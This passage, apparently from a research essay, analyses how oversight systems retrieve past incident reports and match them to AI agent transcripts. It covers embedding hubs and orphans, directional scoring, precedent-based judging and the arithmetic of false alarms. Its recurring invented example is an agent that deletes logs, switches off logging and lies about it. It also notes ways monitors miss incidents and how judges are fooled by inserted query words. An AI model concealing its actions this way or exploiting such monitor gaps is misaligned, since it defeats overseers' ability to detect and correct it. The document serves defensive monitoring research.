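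The habits of English don't explain the reversal curse well, because it also appears in models that have never encountered ordinary language. In one of their tests, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations. Apart from 200 test facts, every fact in the training data appeared in both directions. Models trained to predict the next word still scored near 0% on the reversed test facts, while models trained to fill in hidden words scored 100%.

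The explanation also fits poorly with how models handle facts in the prompt. If models had learned from English that "A is B" doesn't support "B is A", they should also tend not to reverse a fact stated in the prompt, yet they reverse such facts almost perfectly.

Language habits could still affect comparisons. People prefer "a tangerine is like an orange" to the reverse, and a model trained on their writing likely assigns the first sentence a higher probability. It might then rate the more familiar sentence higher. But people's ratings hardly change despite this preference, so it isn't obvious that a model's would. Weissweiler and colleagues also support "rarely reversible" with examples rather than counts, and in several of those examples, reversing the sentence changes the emphasis or the implied standard more than the facts.

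The country ratings are inconclusive. Three of the eight settings in the table used the "and" wording, which would be evidence against a habit tied to "X is similar to Y", but the results are compatible with chance. The "and" wording may not be neutral either, since some pairs have a customary order, such as "night and day". *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that the order of items in logically equivalent "A or B" phrases affected language models' output. Smaller models strongly favoured matching the order of one earlier phrase, while larger ones favoured a match throughout.

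Habits of phrasing may affect judgments of relevance more. People write that a past case is relevant to a present one far more often than the reverse, so a model could score "the report is relevant to the transcript" higher than the reversed sentence because the phrasing is familiar. No experiment has tested this. If it happened, the score would often be correct, but it would reflect familiar wording rather than how the two items relate.

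### An experiment that could separate the causes

The four prompts that separate role from order might produce these invented scores for the log-deletion cases:

| Question | Report first in the prompt | Transcript first in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How relevant is the report to the transcript? | 8 | 6 |
| How relevant is the transcript to the report? | 5 | 3 |

The role effect is the asymmetry score averaged over the two orders, which is (8 + 6)/2 − (5 + 3)/2 = 3. The order effect is the difference between the column averages, which is (8 + 5)/2 − (6 + 3)/2 = 2. A simple swap, in which the item named first in the question also comes first in the prompt, would compare 8 with 3 and give 5, the sum of the two effects. An order effect of −3 would therefore have reduced this difference to zero and hidden the role effect.

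Swapping the items in "How relevant is the report to the transcript?" changes both their roles and which one is mentioned first. Another wording, "For someone judging the transcript, how relevant is the report?", keeps the original roles but mentions the transcript first. Using both wordings would keep an effect of order from being mistaken for an effect of role. Each question also needs a separate chat so that the model can't copy its earlier score.

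Each prompt also needs repeats and rewordings. Potash provides a method for separating a lasting effect from the noise between wordings. Adapted to the asymmetry score, with n pairs of items and K wordings, it is

$$\text{persistent asymmetry}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{\Delta}_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{K}}$$

Here Δ̄ᵢ is the average role effect for pair i over all wordings, and σ̂² is the average variance between wordings for the same pair. Subtracting σ̂²/K removes the noise left after averaging. If the result under the root is negative, the estimate is zero. Two pairs with steady role effects of +2 and −2 have an average effect of zero but a persistent asymmetry of 2. In Potash's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, at 0.26 on his log-odds scale, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM, which was not distinguishable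 from zero. Asking several times and averaging would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's.

Further changes would help to identify the cause of any role effect that remained:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in one direction | Replace bare names with full descriptions | The role effect shrinks |
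| Reading order | Swap the texts but keep the question | The score changes, and the role effect averages out to about zero |
| Familiar phrasing about particular items | Replace real items with invented ones | The role effect shrinks |
| Prominence | Make the other item the more prominent one | The role effect changes sign |

The experimenter could make an invented case more prominent by mentioning it several times earlier in the prompt, much as Polk, Behensky and colleagues showed people one stimulus more often than another. Adding detail would be a worse method because it also lengthens the text, and length alone can affect a judge's scores.

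Prominence would be the hardest cause to confirm. Even with invented cases, a model might have learned a general habit of putting the lesser-known item first. The role effect would then follow prominence even if the model weighed features the same way in both orders. Asking the model to list the features it considered might help, as it did with Aguilar and Medin's participants, but its stated reasons may not match what produced the score.

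The experiment would be cheap. With 21 pairs, four combinations of role and order, three wordings and five repeats, it needs 1,260 prompts per model. Potash ran 1,590 short prompts for about $4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $18 with Claude Opus 5.5, though long transcripts would cost more. If single ratings varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated role effect for each pair would have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a 1-point effect would stand out even for a single pair.

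Finally, the set should include pairs with known answers. Two paraphrases of the same incident report should score equally in both directions. For a question about whether an old decision settles a new case, the experimenter can write pairs in which the answer is yes in one direction and no in the other. A model that scores the paraphrases correctly but fails on the yes/no pairs has learned to give equal scores in both directions, and its asymmetry score for the log-deletion cases would mean very little.

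## Searching a library of past cases from either end

A judge can compare two cases only after a search has brought them together. A search can favour one direction even when it uses cosine similarity, which gives the same score in both directions, because it usually returns only the few highest-scoring items. Whether it returns a particular report therefore depends on what else is in the library.

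A search can find one case from another but not the reverse, even when the distance between them is the same in both directions. If three cases lie at 0, 3 and 4 on a line, the nearest neighbour of the case at 0 is the case at 3, but the nearest neighbour of the case at 3 is the case at 4. A search that returns one result therefore finds 3 when the query is 0, but doesn't find 0 when the query is 3. Returning two results would fix this, but only because each search would then return every other case. In a larger collection, longer lists can differ in the same way.

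The same thing can happen to the log-deletion cases. Suppose again that the disk clean-up transcript has four features and the cover-up report has ten, with three in common. If an embedding marks each feature as present (1) or absent (0), the cosine is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two cases' feature counts.

| Invented pair | Features in each | Shared | Cosine |
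|---|---|---|---|
| Disk clean-up transcript and cover-up report | 4 and 10 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Disk clean-up transcript and the next-closest report | 4 and 6 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Cover-up report and a long transcript of sabotage | 10 and 12 | 8 | 0.73 |

Searching the reports with the short transcript puts the cover-up report first. Searching the transcripts with the report puts the sabotage transcript well ahead of the disk clean-up transcript, and if the archive holds three transcripts like the sabotage one, a top-three search won't return the disk clean-up. There are also usually far more transcripts than reports, so a transcript is ranked against more documents than a report is.

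### Hubs and orphans

Some items appear in far more result lists than others. Let N_k(x) be the number of other items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. For the cases at 0, 3 and 4, with k = 1, the counts are 0, 2 and 1. Every item has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average count is k, and if one item appears more often, the rest must appear less often in total. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) calls items with very high counts hubs, and items with counts at or near zero antihubs.

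Psychologists had studied the same counts earlier. *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, by Tversky, Rinott and Newman, used the average squared count to measure how far a few items dominate a collection. Tversky and Hutchinson (1986) applied this kind of analysis to people's similarity judgments and found that a category name, such as "fruit" in a list of fruits, could be the nearest neighbour of a great many of its members. A broad incident report might similarly dominate a library of specific ones, though nobody has measured this.

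For many kinds of randomly scattered points, theory predicts no hubs. As Radovanović and colleagues recount, N_1 then approaches a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, under which only about 0.4% of items are the nearest neighbour of five or more others. But other results suggest that a small share of points become hubs when there are many dimensions relative to the number of points. Incident libraries may well meet that condition, since *Workerville*'s three libraries hold between 238 and 477 cases, and the embeddings whose sizes Baidya (2026) gives in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* have between 384 and 2,560 dimensions.

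Radovanović and colleagues tested the effect of the number of dimensions by scattering 10,000 random points and counting how often each appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. They measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a balanced distribution and grows as a few points, called hubs, appear much more often than the rest. With evenly spread points and straight-line distance, skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, including collections of text, the correlation between the number of dimensions and skewness was 0.62. Hubs were weaker in the real data than the random points would suggest, probably because real features overlap, so the data effectively vary in fewer dimensions. The text collections used word counts rather than modern embeddings, so they are only indirect evidence about an incident library.

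Hubs tend to sit near the middle of the data. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between an item **y** and all n items in the collection is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

where **m** is the average of all the embeddings. The item that points most nearly in the direction of **m** therefore has the highest average similarity to everything. In high dimensions, most other similarities are nearly equal, so even a small head start can put an item on many lists. (This also suggests why Radovanović and colleagues saw no hubs when they used cosine on normally distributed points. Such points spread evenly in all directions, so none is central.) Real embeddings are often less even. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CLAY*, cite earlier findings that the embeddings of models trained on images and text crowd around a common direction.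 Incident reports that share a template and a vocabulary might crowd together even more.

Antihubs are probably the bigger worry for oversight. *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues, 2012) reports that music recommendation researchers call songs that never appear in any list "orphans". An audit of the library's contents would find an orphaned incident report, but no search starting from a transcript would ever bring it to a judge's attention.

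### Making neighbours mutual

One remedy is to rank pairs by how close each item is to the other *compared with its alternatives*. Schnitzer and colleagues define the mutual proximity of x and y as the share of items j that are farther from x than y is, and also farther from y than x is:

$$MP(x,y)=\frac{\left|\{j:d(x,j)>d(x,y)\}\cap\{j:d(y,j)>d(y,x)\}\right|}{n}$$

Suppose a vague report headed "agent exceeded its permissions" is closer to the disk clean-up transcript than 99% of items are, but only 60% of items are farther from the report than the transcript is. The mutual proximity of the report and the transcript is then at most 0.60. If the figures for a more specific report about log deletion are 97% and 96%, its mutual proximity to the transcript is at least 0.93, so it moves ahead of the vague report.

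Schnitzer and colleagues found that this method greatly reduced hubs and made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate in high-dimensional data. So did a related method that rescales distances by how crowded each item's surroundings are. They also cite a study of image search in which the most popular image appeared in the top ten 1,062 times before such rescaling and 54 times after.

Whether mutual proximity suits a case library depends on why a report is a hub. The vague report appears in many lists because it is vague, but the cover-up report may appear in many because deletion really should make a reviewer think of concealment. Mutual proximity would demote both. Classification accuracy measures how well a search finds items of the same kind, which is a reasonable standard for similarity but not obviously for relevance.

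A simpler option is to return everything within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of items. If x is within the limit of y, then y is within the limit of x, so searches in both directions find the same pairs. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise in networks built this way. But a fixed limit doesn't control the length of the list, so a routine deletion might match 200 reports and an unusual one none.

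### Scores that have a direction

Many search systems use a directional score. Baidya calls an embedding task symmetric if the two texts have similar length, structure and purpose, as with two sentences that may be paraphrases, and asymmetric if they differ substantially, as with a short question and the long passage that answers it. A question rarely repeats the words of its answer, so a model that has only learned to match paraphrases may not connect the two.

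Some models handle this by encoding the same text differently depending on its role. The E5 models, for example, put the label "query" or "passage" in front of each text. If e_Q and e_P are the two encodings, the scores for the two directions are

$$\cos\big(e_Q(\text{transcript}),\,e_P(\text{report})\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(e_Q(\text{report}),\,e_P(\text{transcript})\big)$$

If the encodings are (4, 3) and (3, 4) in one direction and (5, 0) and (3, 4) in the other, the scores are 0.96 and 0.60.

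In Baidya's tests on four English search collections, models trained for search scored much higher than models trained for sentence similarity. The four search models averaged between 0.44 and 0.64 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the list. The two similarity models averaged 0.19 and 0.24. The models differed in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole gap, and none of the collections contained incident reports.

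It isn't clear which kind of task an incident library presents, since transcripts and reports both record an agent's behaviour but differ in purpose and often in length. Queries are usually shorter than the passages they search, but using a forty-page transcript to search for a half-page report reverses this. Using the report to search the transcripts would probably be closer to what search models were trained on. This is a guess about how their training carries over, and it would be easy to check.

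Length also causes a more mechanical problem. Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and Baidya warns that text beyond it disappears without notice. A model with a limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) would embed only the first page or so of a long transcript, so a deletion on page 30 would not affect the search. The standard solution is to split long documents into chunks and embed each one. If an engineer splits the stored documents but not the queries, a search can find a stored transcript by its page-30 deletion, but a search with that same transcript as the query will miss the deletion.

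Other models keep one embedding for each word or word piece. ColBERT, the best-known example, finds the best match in the document for each word of the query and adds up the results:

$$s(q\to d)=\sum_{i\in q}\max_{j\in d}\;\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

Query words with no good match lower a document's score relative to other documents, but extra words in the document don't. Cosine does lower the score for extra features, which matters for the log-deletion cases. A narrow report with only two features, both shared with the disk clean-up transcript, would have a cosine of 2/√8, or 0.71, with that transcript. The cover-up report scores only 0.47, even though it covers three of the transcript's four features and the narrow report covers two. Its score is lower because it includes details the transcript lacks, such as switching off logging and lying about it, but a reviewer needs those details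 to know what to check.

However, a score that never penalises extra content favours long documents. A report that listed every kind of misconduct would cover nearly all the features of any transcript and become a hub for that reason alone. Replacing a symmetric score with a directional one could therefore make the hub problem worse.

A model can also read both texts together and return a score. It can then detect that the agent in the transcript told its user about the deletion and the agent in the report denied it, which two separately computed embeddings may not capture. But the model has to run once for every pair, so comparing 1,000 reports with 100,000 transcripts takes 100 million runs, compared with 101,000 to embed each text once. Baidya describes the usual compromise, in which a fast search produces a short list and a slower model reranks it. The slower model can't recover a report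 that the fast search left out. Its scores may also depend on which text comes first in the prompt, so some of their asymmetry may not reflect relevance.

### Building Tversky's asymmetry into a network

The contrast model can also give a directional score, because it can weight the features unique to one item more heavily than those unique to the other. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) made it usable inside a neural network in *Tversky Neural Networks*. Networks learn by small adjustments, but an item either belongs to a set or doesn't, so they represented each object and each feature as a list of numbers, like an embedding. An object has a feature if the dot product of their lists (the top line of the cosine formula) is positive, and the size of the product measures how strongly it has the feature. The network can then learn the features and the weights θ, α and β from data.

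The researchers replaced ordinary layers, which compare an input with learned prototypes by dot product, with layers of this kind. In an image network that identified bird species, replacing the final layer raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network stayed fixed. When the whole network could adapt, accuracy was nearly the same (83.7% against 83.6%). They also made the change in GPT-2, an early language model, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

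| GPT-2 training | Ordinary layers | Tversky layers |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, separate input and output word lists | 134.06 | 117.59 |
| From scratch, one shared word list | 136.04 | 125.86 |
| From released weights, separate word lists | 34.85 | 32.31 |
| From released weights, one shared word list | 19.99 | 20.46 |

The Tversky version did better in three of the four comparisons, and it had about 30% fewer parameters in the two where models were trained from scratch. But the best model overall was an ordinary one, and each Tversky figure is the best from many settings, while the ordinary model was tried with only one in each comparison. In the trained networks, α was higher than β, as Tversky's focusing hypothesis predicts for people. But α applies to the features of an input and β to those of a learned prototype, so the result doesn't show which of two documents should be treated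 as the input and which as the prototype.

Doumbouya and colleagues did not test document search, but someone could train such a layer on pairs of transcripts and reports that reviewers had labelled as relevant, so that it learned how much a report's extra details should count against that report. The layer can also list the learned features that two items share, which would help an auditor if those features were recognisable. They looked like pen strokes when the items were handwritten digits, but nobody knows whether they would be recognisable for incident reports.

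### Asymmetry from a third document, or from a condition

Albayrakoglu's Semantic Conditional Similarity gets its asymmetry by bringing in another document. For a target T and two sources R and C, it removes from R everything that C also contains, removes from T whatever R and C have in common, and takes the cosine of what remains:

$$SCS(T,R\mid C)=\frac{|T\cap(R\setminus C)|}{\sqrt{|R\setminus C|\cdot|T\setminus(R\cap C)|}}$$

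Here R∖C is the set of words in R but not in C. The asymmetry appears when we swap R and C. In a case library, that would mean swapping two reports, whereas reversing a search swaps a report and a transcript.

An invented example shows what the method would do in a case library, using features in place of words:

- Transcript: deleted logs, full disk, told the user
- Cover-up report: deleted logs, switched off logging, denied it
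- Maintenance report: deleted logs, full disk

Both reports mention deleted logs, so the formula removes that feature. Nothing else in the cover-up report matches the transcript, so it scores 0. The maintenance report still matches on the full disk and scores 1/√2, or 0.71. This ranking is sensible if a reviewer wants to know which report best describes this particular deletion, but a reviewer who wants to know whether any past deletion hid something worse needs the cover-up report, and the deleted logs were its only link to the transcript.

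Albayrakoglu demonstrated the method on made-up sets of letters, where it broke a tie between two sources by discounting one that mostly repeated a third. The score is undefined for two identical reports, because there is nothing to compare. A library of 1,000 reports would require 999,000 scores for every transcript, but a shortlist of ten would require only 90.

A comparison can also be asymmetric because a condition is applied to only one side. Lim and colleagues study image search in which the user specifies the kind of similarity that matters, such as action or colour. An asymmetric method adjusts only the query's embedding to the condition, which is fast but compares a specialised embedding with general ones. A symmetric method adjusts both the query's embedding and the stored ones, which normally means encoding the whole database again for each new condition. *CLAY* avoids this by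 projecting all the existing embeddings onto directions related to the condition. A similar method for text might let a reviewer search for cases that involve similar concealment, but the published work is on images.

### Starting from the transcript or from the incident

An oversight team can search the library with each new transcript, as *Workerville* does with each new episode, or reverse the search and look for each known incident in the new transcripts. If a company has 1,000 incident reports and 100,000 new transcripts a day, and each search returns three results, the first design returns 300,000 results a day. The second, run once a day, returns 3,000.

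| | Search reports with each transcript | Search transcripts with each report |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Results per day | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Transcripts that reach a judge | All of them | At most 3,000 |
| Earliest useful time | When a transcript ends, or sooner | When a batch is complete |
| Likely misses | Reports that others crowd out | Transcripts that others crowd out |

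These figures come from arithmetic, but the likely misses are inferred from how nearest-neighbour search works, because nobody has published a comparison on an incident library.

Either way, the company has to embed the same 101,000 texts, which is cheap. At the $0.025 per million tokens that Baidya reports for a commercial model, embedding 100,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $50. The judge costs more. At the price Potash paid for short prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol, one prompt per transcript would cost about $250 a day, compared with $8 for the 3,000 results of the reverse search. Putting full transcripts in the prompts would multiply both figures. With directional encoders, a company that wanted both searches would also have to embed every text twice, once as a query and once as a passage.

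Starting from transcripts guarantees that each transcript is compared with some reports, but not that every report gets used. If the library holds 200 near-identical reports of harmless deletions, they could easily fill all three places for the disk clean-up and push out the one report about a cover-up. The company can monitor this without labelling anything, by counting how many lists each report appears in. In the example, the average report should appear in 300 lists a day, so one that appears in 20,000 or in none is worth checking. A high count may be legitimate if agents often delete logs.

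Starting from reports gives every incident its own search, so no report is left without transcripts. This works less well when the same thing goes wrong many times at once. If a faulty update leads 500 agents to delete logs on the same day, a search that returns 100 transcripts for the cover-up report will leave out at least 400. A transcript's rank also depends on what else happened that day, so a worrying one that would have come first on a quiet Sunday might come 150th on a busy Monday.

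On the other hand, only this design can look back. When a company discovers a new kind of incident, it can search last year's transcripts with the report and find out whether the same thing happened earlier without anyone noticing. Searching with new transcripts will only catch the next one. (Neither design is much help against misconduct that resembles nothing in the library.)

### Which kind of score to use

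A directional score suits the task, because the details only in the report may help most with the transcript. Baidya's results also favour models trained for search, at least on ordinary search collections.

A symmetric score is easier to audit. Swapping the two texts must leave it unchanged, so any difference reveals a fault, such as a step that shortens transcripts but not reports. With a directional score, a difference may be a fault or may be intended, and an auditor needs labelled examples to tell which. A symmetric score with a fixed cutoff must also produce the same pairs whichever end the search starts from, so an auditor can check one search against the other. It is also the natural choice for finding duplicate reports, since if one report duplicates another, the reverse is also true.

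A company with a library of 1,000 reports may be able to keep both advantages. It could use a symmetric score to fetch 50 reports instead of three, then use a directional model to choose among them. In the earlier example, cosine ranked the cover-up report below the narrow one, but a list of 50 would include both unless dozens of other narrow reports also scored higher than it. The company could check for this by taking reports that reviewers have found useful and seeing how far down the symmetric list they fall.

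## Deciding whether a retrieved case applies

The ten reports that a search fetches for the disk clean-up transcript are only candidates. In *Workerville*, the judge decides which of them apply while reaching its verdict. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) makes that decision a separate step. Its method, first circulated in 2023, is for moderating online comments rather than supervising agents, but it is an early attempt with detailed results.

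### Precedents and cases that don't apply

The method first fetches the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case. A person or a model then sorts them. A fetched case is a "precedent" if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision in the new case. It "doesn't apply" if some critical difference means the argument for the old decision wouldn't hold in the new case. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case, with the closest precedent breaking ties.

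When a past case doesn't apply, the opposite decision doesn't necessarily follow. Chen and Zhang give the example of two legal cases, one involving a minor and the other an adult. That difference may undermine an argument from one case to the other, even if both end the same way. So a reviewer who decides that the cover-up report doesn't apply to the disk clean-up hasn't yet cleared the agent.

In a test of the method, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments in three communities, and 60 crowd workers rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from past decisions and others from written rules. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, did the same tasks. The right answers were the moderators' actual decisions for the comments and, for the posts, the average ratings of people with similar experience of toxic posts.

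| Task | Accuracy gain over rules, people (percentage points) | Accuracy gain over rules, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, for people who have seen toxic posts but never been targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, for people who have been targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

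The gains are large, but some are based on little data. The result for people in the coronavirus community comes from a single batch of ten comments (p = 0.045). The past decisions also came from the same source as the right answers, so they could reveal habits that weren't in the written rules. An oversight library would have the same advantage if the same reviewers kept deciding the cases.

It is less clear how much the sorting contributed. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of treating every fetched case as a precedent, but they don't test whether sorting the cases did better. They do show that the voting rule mattered. After sorting, people also gave their own final decision, which could differ from the vote. In the four groups where the method beat the rules, these decisions were not significantly better than those made from the rules, except in AmItheAsshole, where they were 20 points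 better. Reading relevant cases was apparently not enough to improve decisions reliably when people could then decide as they liked.

The voting rule would need to change for oversight. If the sorter rejects all 15 cases, the method treats them as tied and the closest one still decides the outcome. A moderator has to keep or remove every comment, but a monitor should be able to report that no case in the library applies.

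The model's instructions were also looser than the method's definition of a precedent. GPT-4 Turbo saw one past comment at a time, with the moderator's decision, and had to answer "relevant" or "not relevant". The instructions defined a relevant decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", which equates relevance with similarity. The model still gained at least as much as people did in every group, perhaps because a vote among several cases reduces the effect of a few bad choices. A monitor that raises an alarm after a single match wouldn't have that protection.

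Later moderation systems also decide from past cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) extracts structured features from a comment, retrieves precedents and takes a vote with a threshold. On comments from three Reddit communities, 87% to 90% of the violations it reported were real, and it found 90% to 92% of all violations. Giving a model a few examples instead gave figures of 65% to 71%. By contrast, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives models the five nearest cases and their outcomes without a separate sorting step.

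*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for judicial work, gives a model a set of retrieved court cases and tests whether it can pick out the relevant ones and reject those that are only superficially similar. The same kind of test with agent transcripts would show whether *Workerville*'s judges rely on the right cases, which their safe or unsafe labels can't show.

### Which differences are critical

A sorter needs to know which differences between cases matter. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed asking experts and then checking with the public. They collected 33 questions people might ask an AI system about the law and discussed them with 20 legal experts in six workshops. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether minors played the games, where the company operated and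 what data it collected.

GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question, varying one of these dimensions at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate different kinds of answer are for each version. If their ratings change when only the players' ages change, age is a reason to treat two cases differently.

An oversight team could do this with the disk clean-up by writing one version in which the agent doesn't tell its user, one in which it also switches off logging, and one in which the disk isn't full. If reviewers change their verdict only when the agent hides the deletion, then concealment would determine whether the cover-up report applies. Feng and colleagues describe the process but don't test whether the resulting library improves a model's decisions.

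Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that this doesn't solve a central problem, which is deciding which similarities between cases count. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out, any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others. Reasoning by analogy therefore needs a theory of relevance, which the analogies can't supply. If experts choose which features to vary across the library's cases, they will vary only those they already thought important, and nobody can fully predict which features a model will use when it extends the cases to a new one.

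Caputo would have members of the public choose principles, let a model generate edge cases, and ask people to decide them and explain why. Where people with different principles reach the same decision, the case becomes a fixed point for later ones. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, two reviewers might agree that an agent must not lie about deleting logs, one because users need to trust agents and the other because lies make audits harder. They could record the narrow reason, "stopped because it lied about the deletion", without settling why the lie matters. That record would be much more useful for sorting later cases than the label "unsafe".

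Replacing the experts makes more sense for contested values than for incident reports, because most people wouldn't know that switching off logging just before a deletion is a warning sign. Caputo also suggests that mathematical work on similarity, such as Tversky's, could help specify which dimensions matter. But Tversky's contrast model can only weigh features that someone has already chosen.

### Records of what is allowed

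A library can store the critical differences so that a judge doesn't have to work them out. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises an agent's safety controls after studying records of its failures. The controls are a system prompt, a set of rules, a tool-use policy and a safety memory. The memory holds lessons from failures that persisted through two rounds of revision or came back after a fix.

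Each memory entry has a harmful boundary, which describes what the agent must not do, and a benign boundary, which describes similar behaviour that is fine. It also contains blocked and allowed cases, the records they came from, a confidence level and retrieval keys. The paper doesn't explain the keys, but presumably they are search terms for finding the entry. If so, the keys determine whether the system retrieves an entry, and the boundaries help determine whether it applies. For example, an entry with the key "log deletion" might prohibit deleting logs to hide an action but permit deleting old logs to free space with the user's knowledge. The system would retrieve this entry for the disk clean-up, and the benign boundary would permit it.

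The researchers give an example of such a boundary, although the system stored it as a rule rather than a memory entry. When a user asked an agent to download the best note-taking app, the agent searched the app store and tried to install one. After the revision, the agent could recommend apps but had to leave the installation to the user.

They tested the system on 185 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench that it had not learned from, with and without attacks on the agent.

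| Setup | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.9% | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| SHE before learning | 25.7% | 8.6% | 33.5% |
| SHE after learning | 19.8% | 5.5% | 47.6% |
| SHE after learning, but with its original memory | 26.4% | 7.7% | 40.7% |

Restoring the original memory worsened all three measures more than restoring the original version of any other part. This suggests that the learned entries were useful, although the rise in unsafe behaviour without an attack was only about 12 tasks, each run once. No experiment removed only the benign boundaries, so the benefit may have come from having more entries rather than from pairing blocked behaviour with allowed behaviour.

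GPT-5.5 both wrote the revisions and judged the results, which could have favoured changes that GPT-5.5 rates highly. But the system also improved on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4o, where learning reduced the harm score from 19.8% to 9.8% and raised refusals of harmful requests from 78.4% to 86.4%.

Entries in *Membrane* list conditions sufficient for an "unsafe" verdict, the evidence required, and conditions that make the behaviour safe after all. A judge can check each condition against the transcript instead of forming a general impression of how well the entry and the transcript match.

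### When a relevant case pushes the wrong way

Even a case that applies may not move a model towards its outcome. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave models the facts of past cases without saying how they had ended. DeepSeek approved new requests 23.8 percentage points less often after seeing the facts of approved cases than after seeing those of denied ones. The direction was the same under all nine policies tested. With another set of past cases, the gap was 12.1 points, which could have been chance. With both sets, all six Claude and GPT models also approved requests less often after seeing the facts of approved cases.

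The study offers two explanations. A model may notice what the approved case had and the new one lacks, whether or not the rules make that difference decisive. Or seeing an approved case may just make the model apply a stricter standard. Past cases could also worsen the decisions of a model that judges well without them. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the human answer in 94.9% of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often in each of the four conditions with unlabelled cases.

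Stating the outcomes may not solve the problem, since the study detected no shift towards the recorded outcome in GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra or Claude Opus 5.5. If monitors behave the same way, a report of a flagrant cover-up could make a milder one look acceptable, and an exemplary safe clean-up could make an ordinary one look suspicious. Chen and Zhang's voting rule avoids this particular problem because the model only selects the precedents, and their recorded outcomes determine the decision.

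### Judges that find too much relevant

Sorting also depends on how readily the judge rejects a case. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* compared four small open models with human assessors on passages from web searches. With yes-or-no labels, the models rated between 19% and 45% of passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low. On a four-point scale, they rated 45% to 67% too high, often by calling an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant. The models' confidence did not help identify the errors. On the yes-or-no task, it averaged over 95% whether they were right or wrong.

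Shared words caused some of these errors. The researchers added one sentence to the start of passages that both the models and the human assessors had rated irrelevant. Most models gave only middling scores when the sentence answered the query without using its words. Some scores rose even when the sentence merely listed the query's words. When it repeated the query in full, Gemma 3 4B rated most of the passages perfectly relevant, though Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B made this mistake less often.

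Larger models have made the same mistake. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues inserted queries into passages made of random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these nonsense passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o, a later model, was much more resistant. People judged 33% of the real passages relevant, while GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant and GPT-4o 32%.

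The log-deletion cases share words such as "deleted", "logs" and "server" whatever the agents intended, so a judge that relies on shared words would tend to match innocent deletions with cover-ups. But these experiments used short queries and passages, and a judge may behave differently when comparing two long records. Saha and colleagues also found that some larger, newer models labeled too few documents relevant, so overrating isn't universal. An oversight team would have to measure its own judge's errors on its own cases.

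### What false matches cost

A low error rate for each fetched case can produce a high error rate for each transcript. Suppose that a search fetches k reports for a harmless transcript and that the judge wrongly matches each one with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With ten reports and an error rate of 5%, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

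| Error rate per report | 3 reports fetched | 10 reports fetched | 15 reports fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| 15% | 39% | 80% | 91% |

An error rate of 15% is plausible for an older model. Alaofi and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o imply that it labelled about 15% of irrelevant passages relevant, even though it labelled almost the same number of passages relevant as people did. If a monitor compared each of 100,000 harmless transcripts a day with ten reports and raised an alarm after any match, an error rate of 5% per report would produce about 40,000 false alarms a day. Reducing this to 1,000 would require an error rate of about 0.1% per report.

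Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes one report look relevant to a transcript will often make similar reports look relevant too. Suppose a tenth of harmless transcripts involve deleting something, and the judge wrongly matches half of the reports fetched for these but never errs on the rest. The average error rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of harmless transcripts get a false match. These include nearly every harmless transcript that involves a deletion, so reviewers might learn to ignore alarms about deletions, even when a deletion is a cover-up.

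Requiring at least two matches would reduce the 40% to about 9%, again assuming independence. But a rare kind of incident may have only one report in the library, and the monitor would miss every repetition of it. Another option is to make a false match less harmful. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, a match with a high-risk case gives the guard a larger reasoning budget, so a false match may only slow down a harmless request.

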